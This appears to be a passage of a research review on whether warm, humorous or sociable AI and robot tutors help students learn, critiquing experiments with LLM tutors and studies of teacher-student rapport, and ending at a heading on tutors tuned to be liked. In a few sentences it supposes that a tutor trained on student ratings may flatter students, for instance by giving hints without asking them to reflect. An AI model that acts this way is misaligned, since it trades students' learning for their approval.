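A robot's social behaviour may distract children from the material. In the 2015 experiment, children looked at the social robot for 27 seconds of every minute while it explained prime numbers, and at the asocial one for 17 (p = 0.016), although the worked examples were on the screen. The social behaviour attracted attention, but it is unclear whether this cost the children any learning, since they didn't reliably learn less. In a separate experiment by Herberg and colleagues, however, children did worse on a worksheet when a robot looked towards them than when it looked away, perhaps because it distracted them or because they disliked being watched.

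If novelty causes the distraction, the harm should fade as children get used to the robot. Teachers in Baxter and colleagues' study said the robots disrupted lessons in the first week but not in the second. Children's preference for playing with the robot over other activities also seemed to decline, though not significantly, so their interest in it may wear off too. Konijn and Hoorn's pupils met their robot three times over three weeks and still gained about as much from the neutral version, but each spent only about 15 minutes with it.

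## Experiments with warm and neutral LLM tutors

Unlike the scripted characters and robots in earlier experiments, an LLM tutor can refer to the sign Ruth has just got wrong when it encourages her, so it has a better chance of coordinating with her as well as being friendly. There is little evidence yet on whether this helps students learn. *Chatting with an LLM-based AI elicits affective and cognitive processes in education*, a paper on education for sustainable development, notes that researchers have rarely studied the emotions that generative chatbots produce or how those emotions affect learning.

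The main evidence comes from three experiments that varied an AI tutor's social manner and then tested students. Other studies collected students' opinions or varied something related to warmth, such as whose face the tutor had.

### Emotional support from a study chatbot

Diordiev and colleagues randomly assigned their 144 high-school students to one of three chatbots. The first was ordinary ChatGPT. The second prompted students to plan, monitor and review their own work, which psychologists call self-regulated learning. The third gave the same prompts and also offered emotional support. Comparing the third chatbot with the second would show what emotional support adds, whereas comparing it with ChatGPT would also include the effect of the study prompts.

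Students improved in conceptual knowledge and transfer with all three chatbots. Both study chatbots did better than ChatGPT at getting students to regulate their work as they did it. Only the emotionally supportive one did significantly better than ChatGPT on enjoyment and boredom. The researchers also measured trust, hopelessness and confidence, but the preprint's abstract reports no such advantage for them.

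These results compare each study chatbot with ChatGPT, and the abstract doesn't report a comparison between the two study chatbots. The results therefore don't show that emotional support made the work more enjoyable. Suppose the supportive chatbot scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than ChatGPT on enjoyment and the plain study chatbot scored 0.35 higher. With 48 students per group, a difference has to exceed about 0.40 to be significant, so only the supportive chatbot would differ significantly from ChatGPT, even though the two study chatbots were just 0.10 apart.

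The preprint and the journal version also give different impressions of how well students remembered the material. According to the preprint, only the ChatGPT group's scores fell significantly between the test after the lesson and the follow-up. The journal version appeared in the *British Journal of Educational Technology* in October 2026. According to a summary of this version in Stanford SCALE's *Outcomes*, an online list of studies with AI-written, human-reviewed summaries, the groups did not differ significantly in how much their scores changed between the two tests.

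Both statements can be true. Suppose students who used ChatGPT lost 5 points by the follow-up, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 9, while students who used a study chatbot lost 2 points, with an interval from −2 to 6. Only the first loss is statistically significant. But the difference between the losses is 3 points, with an interval from about −3 to 9, so the study chatbot may not have reduced the loss at all. The journal's comparison is the one that matters when choosing a chatbot.

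Neither account includes a memory benefit from the emotional support, since students who used the plain study chatbot didn't decline significantly either. A modest benefit is still possible, because an experiment with 48 students per group could easily miss one.

### Sociability and agency

In the conference poster *When Warmth Hurts Learning*, Wang and Deng (2026) tested four combinations of sociability and agency in an AI tutor. Sociability improved retention and agency improved transfer, but the two together impaired transfer.

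Social agency theory predicts that sociability benefits transfer more than retention. A gain in retention alone fits better with immediacy theory, which is about attention.

The poster's three-sentence abstract doesn't give the number of students, the size of any effect, the instructions to the tutors or the time between lesson and test. It also doesn't define agency, a word psychologists often use for a machine's apparent ability to think and act for itself. A tutor could show agency by talking about its plans or by choosing the next exercise, but choosing exercises would change the teaching as well as the tutor's manner.

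"Impaired transfer" could mean that students did worse than with agency alone, or worse than with neither friendliness nor agency. Suppose they scored 50 on transfer with the plain tutor and 60 with the tutor that had agency. If they scored 54 with both features, adding friendliness lowered scores by 6 points, but students still did better than with the plain tutor. If they scored 45, they did worse than with the plain tutor. A designer would want to know which happened before making a capable tutor less friendly.

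Wang and Deng examined two features and their interaction on two kinds of test, which gives at least six effects. If none were real and the statistical tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 26%. Interactions also need much larger samples than simple comparisons, so the finding about combining the features most needs replication.

### A tutor that jokes about the lesson

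*Lightening the load* (Xie, Liu and Hu, 2026) reports the most fully documented result in favour of a livelier LLM tutor. The tutor ran on Doubao 1.5-Pro, a Chinese LLM, and taught 116 university students about 12 common flaws in experimental design. For half the students, the researchers told the model to be neutral and serious and to avoid any emotional expression. For the other half, they told it to be humorous and entertaining, with jokes and internet slang closely related to the material. They also split each half between yes/no and open-ended questions.

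The tutor explained one flaw at a time by text chat and asked two questions about it. After a wrong answer, it explained the flaw again and asked two more. The lesson took 15 to 25 minutes. Students then left the app and tried to list the 12 flaws, explain them and say how to correct each one, for a maximum of 36 points.

| Questions | Serious tutor | Humorous tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 10.9 (29 students) | 13.0 (28 students) |
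| Open-ended | 11.8 (29 students) | 16.6 (30 students) |

Humour raised scores by about 3.5 points on average (p = 0.022; d roughly 0.43, confidence interval 0.06 to 0.80). The gain looks larger with open-ended questions, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Students with the humorous tutor were also more motivated (d ≈ 0.8), found the tutor more engaging (d ≈ 0.9) and rated the material as less complex.

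The result is compatible with the research on seductive details, because this tutor joked about the experimental flaws. Students didn't report more load from distractions with the humorous tutor. Chat about Ruth's weekend might well have a different effect from a joke about a badly chosen control group.

Xie and colleagues' data give little support to their suggestion that motivation and good mood may explain why students remembered more. Across the 116 students, test scores were unrelated to motivation (r = −0.03), positive emotion (r = −0.02) or how funny students found the lesson (r = 0.01). If enjoyment had helped students remember more, those who enjoyed themselves most should have tended to score higher.

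The motivation scores may also have a problem. They correlate at 0.965 with the humour ratings, although the motivation questionnaire asks about curiosity and interest and the humour questionnaire asks about laughing. Given the reliability of the two scales (Cronbach's alphas of 0.93 and 0.88), random error should normally keep the correlation below about 0.90. The scales may have overlapped, or the table may contain an error.

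Another possibility is that the humorous tutor explained the material better. The model wrote a new lesson from the same source text in every conversation. To joke about an experiment with no control group, it might have had to invent a concrete example, which students would remember more easily than a definition. Two graduate students and a professor checked that the tutor kept to its assigned style and that beginners could follow it, but these checks don't show that the serious and humorous explanations were equally good.

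The experiment also had no delayed test. It had no pre-test either, so the humorous group may have known slightly more from the start. A difference had to reach about 0.37 standard deviations to be significant, so the true effect may well be smaller than the measured one.

### Tutors that students liked better

Sonlu, Bendiksen and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these studies, *The Effects of Embodiment and Personality Expression on Learning*. They asked 210 people to learn about a difficult subject, such as string theory or blockchain, from GPT-3.5. The model played either an extroverted teacher who gave "friendly and polite" answers or an introverted one who gave "short and unfriendly" answers. The teacher was a voice with text, an animated figure, or an animated figure whose face and movements also matched its personality.

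People rated the friendly teacher higher on emotional engagement, meaning how much they liked it and found it motivating (d ≈ 0.4), but not significantly higher on how much they thought they had learned. Giving the teacher a body made no significant difference to either rating.

Sonlu and colleagues nevertheless write that the friendly personality led to better learning outcomes, based on people's answers to open questions. By their count, 80 of the 105 people with a friendly teacher said they had learned something new, compared with 69 of the 105 with an unfriendly one. That difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1), and the learning is self-reported. People also had to explain the topic in their own words, and fewer of those with a friendly teacher gave short answers (48 versus 63). But they could look back at the conversation while they wrote, so this wasn't an unassisted test, and a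 long answer isn't necessarily correct. The version published a year later, *Effects of Embodiment and Personality in LLM-Based Conversational Agents* (2025), doesn't mention learning in its title.

*MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematics tutor that estimates a student's emotion from her messages and her face on a webcam. The tutor tries to motivate her if she seems frustrated or bored and challenges her if she seems happy. Thirty people aged 15 to 55 used the tutor with and without this feature, and took multiple-choice quizzes before and after.

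Kar and colleagues state in a heading that empathetic responses improve learning, but under it they report how long people's facial expressions lasted. Positive expressions lasted 1.14 seconds on average with empathetic responses on and 0.93 seconds with them off (p = 0.046). People were also generally more satisfied with them on. Smiles are evidence of enjoyment rather than learning, and the researchers note that a smile can also express sarcasm or frustration.

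The tutor often misjudged how people felt. When people later reviewed their conversations, they agreed with its estimate 60% of the time. About 43% of the moments it classed as negative were not, so it must often have tried to cheer up someone who was fine. If rapport depends on coordination, comforting people at the wrong moment could weaken it.

The paper's headline figure, a 23-point gain, comes from a separate evaluation without students. A program compared the tutor's replies with those of a human teacher and rated the tutor's higher 82% of the time with emotional information and 59% without it. With a longer prompt, the same model's replies were rated higher 46% of the time, with or without the emotional information.

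### Feeling close to a tutor and scoring lower

Two further studies are often relevant to arguments about friendly AI tutors, although neither used an LLM that chatted with students. In both, performance was worse when the tutor seemed more sociable or familiar.

Ackermann, Henke and colleagues (2025), in *Physical embodiment and anthropomorphism of AI tutors*, studied 56 students, aged about 18 on average, who used a tutoring system called Betty's Brain. Half saw its robot tutor on the screen, and the other half also had a physical robot beside them. The physical robot made no significant difference to students' progress through the task, and students rated it no more sociable than the on-screen version.

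Across both groups, students who found the tutor more sociable made less progress. Qadir and Mumtaz cite a coefficient of β = −0.28, which means that students who rated the tutor one standard deviation more sociable made about 0.28 standard deviations less progress, other things being equal. They attribute this to distraction, but Ackermann and colleagues did not measure distraction or assign students to a more sociable tutor. Perhaps students who struggled got more help and so saw the tutor as more sociable. Progress in Betty's Brain is also performance with the system's help, so the result is weak evidence of what students could do later on their own.

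Students who enjoyed the first half of the session more also made more progress, but enjoyment in the second half didn't predict progress. How sociable students found the tutor was unrelated to their enjoyment in either half.

*Mirroring the Past* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of harm because it reports an experiment that varied the tutor. Thirty-six young adults in China watched two AI-generated videos about a local culture from more than 3,000 years ago. A narrator with the viewer's own face and a copy of their voice presented one video, and a standard female character presented the other. The researchers varied the order of the narrators and which video each one presented, so differences between the videos should have cancelled out.

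| Measure | Narrator like the viewer | Standard narrator | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of connection with the narrator | 5.01 | 4.31 | 0.002 |
| Eeriness | 0.47 | −0.73 | < 0.001 |
| Quiz score straight after | 56.4 | 63.5 | 0.018 |

People felt more connected to the narrator who looked like them and became more absorbed in the story, but they remembered less of it. Several said in interviews that they couldn't stop looking at themselves. This finding fits with the evidence that sociable robots attract attention that might otherwise go to the lesson.

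It is weak evidence about warmth, though. A narrator can resemble a student without being kind to her, and the eeriness may have caused the harm. The copied voice came from a recording of 10 to 15 seconds, so it may also have been harder to listen to. Gong and colleagues suggest introducing such a narrator gradually and keeping it off the screen for much of the lesson.

### How the designs compare

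The seven studies differ most in whether the researchers kept the teaching the same and whether they tested learning.

| Study | People | What differed | Was the teaching the same? | Evidence about learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diordiev and colleagues | 144 | Emotional support added to a study chatbot | Same study prompts, but the chatbot's replies could differ | Knowledge and transfer tests after the lesson and at a follow-up |
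| Wang and Deng | Not in the abstract | Sociability and agency | Not in the abstract | Retention and transfer |
| Xie and colleagues | 116 | Humorous or serious style | Same source text and kinds of question, but different explanations | Recall straight after the lesson |
| Sonlu and colleagues | 210 | Friendly or unfriendly personality, with or without a body | No, the unfriendly teacher also gave short answers | People's own opinions |
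| Kar and colleagues | 30 | Whether the tutor responded to emotion | No, the emotion also decided whether it challenged the student | Quizzes before and after, but the evidence offered for learning is facial expressions |
| Gong and colleagues | 36 | Narrator's face and voice | Yes, fixed videos | Quiz straight after |
| Ackermann and colleagues | 56 | Physical robot or on-screen only | Same tutoring system | Progress within the system |

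Three experiments tested whether a tutor's manner affects learning. Two reported that a more sociable or humorous tutor improved retention, tested either immediately or at an unstated time, and one of these also reported that such a tutor harmed transfer when combined with agency. The third did not report that emotional support improved learning. None combined a large sample, the same teaching in every condition, and a delayed test taken without help.

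### Why a warm prompt also changes the teaching

Researchers usually make an LLM tutor warm by adding a sentence or two to its instructions. This changes every reply the model writes, so it can affect much more than tone.

Warm and neutral tutors differ most obviously in the length of their answers. Sonlu and colleagues instructed only the unfriendly teacher to give short answers. Some participants complained that the friendly teacher's answers were too long and padded, while at least one with an unfriendly teacher reported learning little because the replies were so brief. Even if a prompt doesn't mention length, praise and sympathy take time to read, so students either get less practice or spend longer with the tutor.

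A warm prompt can also change how much help a student gets. Suppose Ruth writes that 3x + 7 = 22 means 3x = 29. A neutral tutor might ask what she should do with the 7. A tutor prompted to be supportive might say she is nearly there, explain that subtracting 7 gives 3x = 15, and tell her to divide by 3. She would feel better and get the equation right, but she would have done less of the work. If she then scored lower on a test, the cause could be the extra help rather than the warmth.

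Changing only the help a tutor gives can affect test scores as much as one could reasonably expect warmth to. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared an LLM tutor that asked students guiding questions after a mistake with lessons that only gave explanations. Students with the questioning tutor scored 9 percentage points higher on transfer questions about what they had practised, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations (p = 0.048). They did no better on a topic they had not practised. A friendly prompt could therefore hide a real benefit of warmth by making the tutor ask fewer guiding questions, or create a false one by making it ask more.

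Students also don't always like help that makes them think. In a 2026 study of programming hints by Choi and colleagues, listed by Stanford SCALE, students who had to reflect before they received a hint wrote better reflections but were less satisfied with the hints. A model trained to please students may therefore give hints without asking them to reflect first.

Emotional instructions can also change the quality of teaching by making the prompt more complicated. Kar and colleagues tested their emotional instructions on several models and had other language models judge the replies. When they added emotion to a detailed prompt, the share of replies that properly identified the student's mistake fell from 86% to 22% for Llemma, a small mathematics model. It stayed at 87% for the larger LearnLM. Llemma is an extreme case, but it shows that researchers need to check the mathematics in both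 the warm and neutral versions of a tutor.

People don't judge a machine's warmth and competence separately. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), raising a model's warmth from minimal to maximal increased ratings of its warmth by 2.8 points and of its competence by 0.4. Raising its competence from minimal to maximal had a larger effect on the other rating, increasing perceived warmth by about 0.9. A tutor that explains algebra well may therefore seem warmer. Engineering students in a study by Shao and colleagues, also on Stanford SCALE's list, felt that chatbots helped them most with relieving the frustration of not being able to do something and least with feeling connected to others.

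Correlations between rapport and learning are hard to interpret because good teaching could produce both. Early pilot studies by Guo and Syed (2026), in *Designing AI Tutors*, suggest that the quality of a tutor's responses is central to how students see it and whether they want to keep using it. Guo and Syed conclude that the value of human-like features still needs controlled testing.

### How to change only the warmth

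A cleaner experiment would separate what the tutor teaches from how it words it. One program would look at Ruth's answer and choose the next move, such as asking what to do with the 7 without revealing the result. A second would turn this into either a plain or a warm message:

- **Plain:** "The next step is to deal with the 7. What could you do to both sides?"
- **Warm:** "You're on the right track, Ruth. What could you do to both sides about the 7?"

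Both versions should pass through the second program, since rewriting can introduce mistakes. The messages also need to be about the same length. If the warm version is longer, researchers could add something neutral to the plain one, such as a reminder of which problem the student is on. A third group that receives short, plain messages would show whether length matters by itself.

In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring*, Feng, Fleig and colleagues (2026) used a similar control with simulated students. They generated 960 conversations, gave several versions of a tutor the same conversation history, and had each write a one-sentence reply. Human raters found that information about the student's facial expression made the replies more empathetic without making the teaching less clear. No real students used these tutors, and Feng and colleagues say that a test with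 real learners should come next.

The same method can't fully control a conversation with a real student, because what the student writes depends on what the tutor has said. A student who feels comfortable with the warm tutor may admit that she is confused and so get more explanation. That extra help would be a result of the warmth, so removing it would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. Researchers should therefore give both tutors the same rule for deciding what help to give, and let the amount of help vary with what students do.

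Researchers can check afterwards whether the teaching was the same in both conditions. Vu and colleagues had one person play both a "human" and an "AI" tutor, and compared the number of messages, words per message and session length between the two. After the tenth student, they also stopped telling the tutor which role applied, in case knowing it affected the teaching. Researchers testing LLM tutors could also count how often each version revealed an answer, and ask people who don't know the study's purpose to rate the explanations with the friendly words removed.

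It also helps to vary warmth and information separately, as *The Impact of Emotional Feedback and Elaborated Feedback of a Pedagogical Agent* did with an on-screen agent and about 110 learners. Learners received emotional feedback, fuller explanations, both, or neither. Fuller explanations improved transfer, but emotional feedback made no significant difference (p = 0.24). The published test statistic and effect size for the explanations are inconsistent, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

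In this design, every student counts towards both comparisons, so researchers could also vary the explanations without needing more students to detect an effect of warmth. The trial should include immediate, delayed and transfer tests, all taken without the tutor, since Adak and colleagues warn against treating the three as interchangeable.

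## Human tutors and platforms in use: does a relationship bring more learning?

If rapport helps students learn, the clearest evidence should come from human teaching, because a teacher can care about a student, remember her and work with her for a whole year. The SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a 2026 guide from Stanford University, reports that many practitioners see strong relationships as a key reason why tutoring works, and that students seem to attend more, feel more motivated and learn more when they keep the same tutor. However, a tutor who works with a student all term also learns which mistakes she tends to make, such as dropping minus signs, so keeping the same tutor could help her even if the two never became close.

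### Students who get on with their teachers

Students who have a good relationship with their teacher tend to do better at school. In *The influence of affective teacher-student relationships on students' school engagement and achievement*, Roorda, Koomen and colleagues (2011) pooled 99 studies, 61 of which measured positive relationships and achievement in a total of 52,718 students. In *Creating Birds of Similar Feathers*, Gehlbach, Brinkworth and colleagues (2016) report that in secondary schools the correlation with achievement ranges from 0.13 to 0.28, and the correlation with engagement from 0.30 to 0.45. With a correlation of 0.2, a student whose relationship with her teacher is one standard deviation better than average would typically do better than about 58% of students.

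*Teacher-Student Relationships and Student Outcomes* (Emslander, Holzberger and colleagues, 2025) combined 26 meta-analyses covering about 2.64 million students. It found good relationships about as closely related to achievement as to motivation, engagement and well-being. So researchers agree that good relationships and good results go together, but they disagree on whether relationships are more closely linked to engagement than to achievement.

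Studies have found that teachers' nonverbal immediacy, such as smiling and eye contact, correlates more strongly with how students feel about a course than with how well they master the material. In 2006, Allen, Witt and Wheeless analysed data on 834 students and found that immediacy had a correlation of 0.49 with affective learning, which is roughly how much students like the subject and the course, but only 0.17 with cognitive learning, or mastery of the material. The same researchers had earlier reviewed 81 studies and found that immediacy was much more closely related to students' attitudes and their sense of having learned than to their performance on tests.

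Allen and colleagues propose that closeness motivates students, who then learn more. Closeness had a correlation of 0.49 with affective learning, which had a correlation of 0.15 with cognitive learning. If motivation were the only link, the correlation between closeness and cognitive learning should be about 0.49 × 0.15 = 0.07, but they found more than twice that. Perhaps teachers who smile and look at the class also explain things more clearly.

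Ogan, Sinha, Cassell and others have studied rapport between students who tutor each other. The studies that *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* cites linked rapport to more completed problems and more explaining. Explaining one's reasoning often helps people learn, so rapport might lead to learning this way. But cause and effect could also be reversed, because a student who understands the material has more to explain, and a pair that is getting through its problems has more reason to enjoy the session.

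### Do good relationships cause good results?

The same doubt applies to classroom teachers. If Ruth does well in algebra, she hears more praise and less criticism, and may come to like her teacher because of it. Her teacher may also like her more. A third factor, such as how hard she works, could improve both her grades and the relationship.

Data from Gehlbach and colleagues show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Students rated their relationship with a teacher in the eighth or ninth week of term. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with grades from the end of the tenth week and the same correlation with grades from the fifth week. We would expect this if good grades made students like their teachers, but a relationship that was already good by the fifth week could also explain it.

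Studies that follow students over time can only partly show whether good relationships improve results. Di Lisio, Halty and colleagues (2025) reviewed such studies in *The longitudinal associations between teacher-student relationships and school outcomes*, and suggest that better relationships can protect students from disengagement and underachievement. But a student who did well at primary school may get on with her new teacher and also do well the following year, so a good relationship can come before good results without causing them.

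To test whether better relationships bring more learning, Gehlbach and colleagues tried to improve some at random among 315 ninth-grade students and 25 teachers at an American high school. Everyone answered 28 survey questions, such as what they would do with an unexpected day off. The researchers then gave each teacher a list of five things he or she had in common with each of about half the students in one class. Separately, they gave some students a list of five things they had in common with the teacher, and the others a list of things they had in common with students in another state.

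About five weeks later, students and teachers who had received these lists saw themselves as more similar to each other. The students didn't report a clearly better relationship with their teacher (0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.36). The teachers did report better relationships with the students on their lists, and those students' grades at the end of the quarter were higher by 0.21 points on a four-point scale, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43.

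These grades are a poor measure of learning because the teachers awarded them. Each teacher decided how to combine homework, quizzes and other work, and might have graded students more generously after warming to them. The teachers may also have taught some students differently. They reported more interaction with the mainly Black and Latino students on their lists, and the gain in grades seemed to be concentrated in this group. Gehlbach and colleagues write that the lists appear to have reduced the school's achievement gap by over 60%, but this estimate comes from an exploratory analysis, and the interval for these students' grades runs from −0.04 to 0.75.

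If the effect is real, it seems to have come from a change in the teachers' feelings, since the students felt much the same about the relationship. A teacher who likes a student may spend longer on that student's questions, but an LLM tutor can give every student its full attention anyway, so students may gain little from being liked by it.

*Taking It to the Next Level* (Robinson, Scott and Gottfried, 2019) describes a repeat of the experiment at a large, diverse public university. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded the trial, it covered 2,749 students and 120 instructors. The researchers looked at objectively marked final exams, such as multiple-choice tests, which leave instructors little room to mark generously. The lists had no significant effect on these scores or on whether students were still enrolled the following year. More than half of the students were Hispanic or Latino,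 so a large benefit for Latino students like the one at the high school would probably have shown up.

The lists again made people feel more similar but didn't improve relationships from either side. The trial shows that pointing out similarities doesn't raise exam scores, but it doesn't show what a better relationship would do. In exploratory analyses, students with better relationships still had better outcomes.

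More substantial attention from a teacher may have a larger effect. *My Professor Cares* reports an experiment in which professors did specific things to help college students from underrepresented groups succeed. The students thought better of the professor and earned higher course grades, and the benefits persisted. Because the professors were trying to help students succeed as well as show interest in them, we can't tell how much of the gain came from feeling cared for.

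### When human tutors increased the use of an AI tutor

A relationship could also help by getting students to spend more time with a tutor, even if they learn no faster per minute. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in randomised trials in two American school districts. All 355 children, in grades 1 to 5, were supposed to use an AI reading tutor for at least two 30-minute sessions a week. The researchers randomly chose 120 of them to have a human tutor as well.

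The human tutors worked with two to five children at a time and didn't teach reading. They started each session with a ten-minute check-in. The children then used the AI tutor for 15 minutes while the human tutors encouraged them and sorted out technical problems. A short reflection followed. In one district, programme staff ran the sessions after school, and in the other, middle-school students who did well in English ran them during school hours.

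Without a human tutor, many children never used the AI tutor, although they had time set aside for it. The share was 39% in the after-school district and 47% in the other district.

| | After-school district | In-school district |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per week without a human tutor | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes with a human tutor | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Stories per week without a human tutor | 0.28 | 1.14 |
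| Extra stories with a human tutor | 0.20 (71% more) | 0.92 (80% more) |
| Difference in final reading scores, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | −0.05 (−0.22 to 0.12) | −0.13 (−0.41 to 0.15) |

Children with a human tutor used the AI tutor more, even though they had only half as much time for it in each session. Robinson and colleagues call the number of stories "engagement", meaning behavioural engagement. The percentages look large because initial use was close to zero. In the after-school district, 0.20 extra stories a week is one more story every five weeks.

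Reading scores didn't improve in either district, but a few extra minutes a week with the AI tutor could hardly have produced a measurable gain. According to the company that provides the AI tutor, children usually begin to benefit once they use it for 30 minutes a week. Suppose that 30 minutes a week for 22 weeks, or 660 minutes, would raise reading scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and that gains are proportional to time. Over the whole study, children with a human tutor in the after-school district used the AI tutor for about 22 extra minutes, so their expected gain is 0.3 × 22/660 = 0.01 standard deviations. In the other district, they used it for about 98 extra minutes, for an expected gain of about 0.04.

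By the formula n ≈ 15.7/d², detecting a gain of 0.01 would take more than 150,000 children in each group. The after-school trial had 84 in one group and 90 in the other. The expected gain would be even smaller if children learn nothing from the first few minutes each week. We therefore can't tell from these trials whether engagement leads to learning. They do show that a large percentage rise in engagement can be far too small to matter.

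They also don't isolate the effect of a relationship. The human tutors built relationships, but they also fixed technical problems and set rules for the group, and simply having someone in the room may have kept children on task. The effect also varied a lot between sites. At one after-school site, children with a human tutor averaged 6.6 minutes a week and the others averaged 1.1. At another, children with a tutor averaged 1.2 minutes and the others 2.5. Each site had only about 15 to 30 children per group, so some of this variation is probably chance.

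Having a human tutor did not clearly change the share of children in either district who ever used the AI tutor. If a person in the room couldn't change that, a friendlier AI tutor probably couldn't either, because a child has to open the program before it can encourage her.

Among the children without a human tutor, those who used the AI tutor tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education. A company that compared its frequent users with everyone else would therefore find higher reading scores among the frequent users, even if its product taught them nothing.

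### Does the tutor have to be human?

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) compared AI and human tutoring by text chat. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15, worked through short mathematics units on the Eedi platform at five British secondary schools. A student who got the first question in a unit wrong received either a prewritten hint from Eedi or a chat with a tutor, depending on her randomly assigned group. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either an expert human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM and could edit or rewrite it before the student saw it.

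| What students did after getting help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the original question or a follow-up right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best evidence of learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. Human tutors led written hints by 26 percentage points when students retried the original question, but by only 4.5 points at the start of the next unit. Much of what a tutor adds during practice may not carry over to new problems.

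Students did 5.5 points better on the new topic after a chat with LearnLM than after one with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so LearnLM may have had a large advantage or none. The LearnLM team estimates a 93.6% probability that it was better. The trial had no delayed test, and one question on the next topic is a narrow measure of transfer.

The human tutors had more opportunity to build rapport because they could remember a student from an earlier chat, while LearnLM had no information about past sessions. One tutor said she liked to greet a returning student by name and missed this in LearnLM's drafts. Yet students who chatted with a human tutor alone did no better on any of the three measures than students who chatted with LearnLM, so any rapport the tutors built gave their students no visible advantage.

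Human tutors supervised every LearnLM chat, so this doesn't mean that an AI tutor can do without people. The tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages. Of these edits, 44% (about 11% of all messages) adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience, and 20% (about 5% of all messages) adjusted the tone or persona. In Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's terms, the tutors corrected LearnLM's coordination more often than its positivity. Some tone edits made messages less bubbly, since one tutor thought the model's emojis seemed "a bit fake" and that students noticed.

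The SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a second trial, in which every student had a human tutor but only some tutors had Tutor CoPilot, an AI tool that suggests replies to tutors during a chat. Among 1,000 elementary-school students, those whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain reached 9 points for students of less experienced and lower-rated tutors.

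Tutors with the tool were 10 points more likely to ask students to explain their thinking, while those without it relied more on generic encouragement. The researchers think better teaching probably explains the gain. Students evidently learned more when tutors replaced some encouragement with good questions, but the trial didn't vary encouragement separately, so it doesn't show that encouragement was useless.

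### When students only think the tutor is human

Studies comparing human and AI tutors usually differ in the teaching as well as the tutor's identity. Vu and colleagues kept the teaching the same and changed only the label by having one person play both a "human" and an "AI" tutor for 27 computer science students.

Students' median rating of their connection with the tutor was 19 out of 24 when the tutor was labeled human and 16 when it was labeled AI. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.038), because the researchers had set the threshold at 0.0125 to account for testing four outcomes. Students rated their own competence at 10 out of 12 under both labels, so the label may have affected how close they felt to the tutor but not how capable they felt.

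Five students felt more pressure or anxiety when they believed a person was helping, and one said an AI wouldn't judge her mistakes. A student who is less embarrassed may ask more questions, which could make up for a weaker connection with an AI. But some students said the pressure made them try harder.

The label also changed how some students wrote. Seven gave the supposed AI more detail because they expected a human to work out what they meant, although three others did the opposite. Putting a question clearly can help a student learn, so some students might think more if they expect the tutor to understand less. One student greeted the supposed human with a joke and was frustrated when the tutor stuck to the script. Students may forgive such a reply more easily from an AI tutor if they expect less social skill from it.

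Vu and colleagues didn't test learning, and they didn't check whether students believed the labels. Several students thought the supposed human sounded like an AI, which would have made any difference smaller.

An older experiment they describe did measure performance. Lipnevich and Smith gave students detailed feedback on their essays and said it came from either an instructor or a computer. The label made little difference to the students' performance. In a follow-up, some students who thought the feedback came from a computer discounted the praise because they assumed the computer praised everyone the same way. This fits the idea that praise loses some of its emotional value when it comes from a machine, while a machine's advice remains useful.

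Labels affect other people's opinions too. In *Large Language Model–Generated Tutoring Responses Receive Higher Ratings*, adults and schoolteachers judged replies to third- and fourth-grade students. Trained tutors had written some during real lessons, and a language model had written others for the same points in the conversation. When the label was the same, people rated the model's replies as more effective, engaging and responsive. But they gave identical replies lower ratings when they thought an AI had written them. These ratings came from adult onlookers, so they don't show how much a child would learn from either kind of reply.

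### Better practice problems

An AI tutor can also hold students' attention by setting problems at the right level. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes a 2026 experiment by Chung and colleagues with nearly 800 high-school students in Taiwan, who were learning to program in Python in a five-month after-school course. All of them used the same AI tutor, which was designed not to give away answers. Chatbots without this safeguard can harm learning. Half of the students worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem based on their answers, their code edits and the quality of their conversations with the tutor.

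Students with personalised problems did better on the final exam. Chung's team equated the difference with six to nine months of extra schooling, though Chung concedes that this is "not a perfect estimate". Since both groups had the same tutor, a friendlier manner can't explain the result.

The personalised group also spent about three more minutes on each problem, and about an hour on each module, compared with half an hour or less for the other group. The researchers think these students did better because they were more engaged. If so, the algorithm increased behavioural engagement by choosing suitable problems, and that engagement led to learning. But students may also have taken longer because their problems were harder. The experiment can't separate the benefit of extra practice time from the benefit of learning more in each minute.

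Even so, Chung and colleagues' algorithm roughly doubled practice time that was already substantial, while the human tutors in the reading trials added between one and four minutes a week. But the students were very different. The Taiwanese students had volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications, and many were highly motivated, whereas nearly half of the American children never opened the program.

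Beginners gained most from the personalised problems, while students who already knew some Python did just as well with the fixed series as with the personalised one. Students from less elite schools also seemed to benefit more. This is encouraging for students who need extra help, but better problems may do little for a child who won't start working on them. Ken Koedinger, who helped to pioneer computer tutoring, is trying to reach such students by having AI models alert remote human tutors when a student's attention drifts. He told The Hechinger Report that his team is "having more success".

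## What happens when a tutor is tuned to be liked

A company that runs an AI tutor can find out within seconds whether a student liked a reply, but may have to wait weeks to find out whether the student learned from it. Ratings are therefore a convenient guide for improving a tutor, but they work well only if students like the replies that teach them most and training a language model to be liked doesn't damage anything else.

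### Felt learning and actual learning

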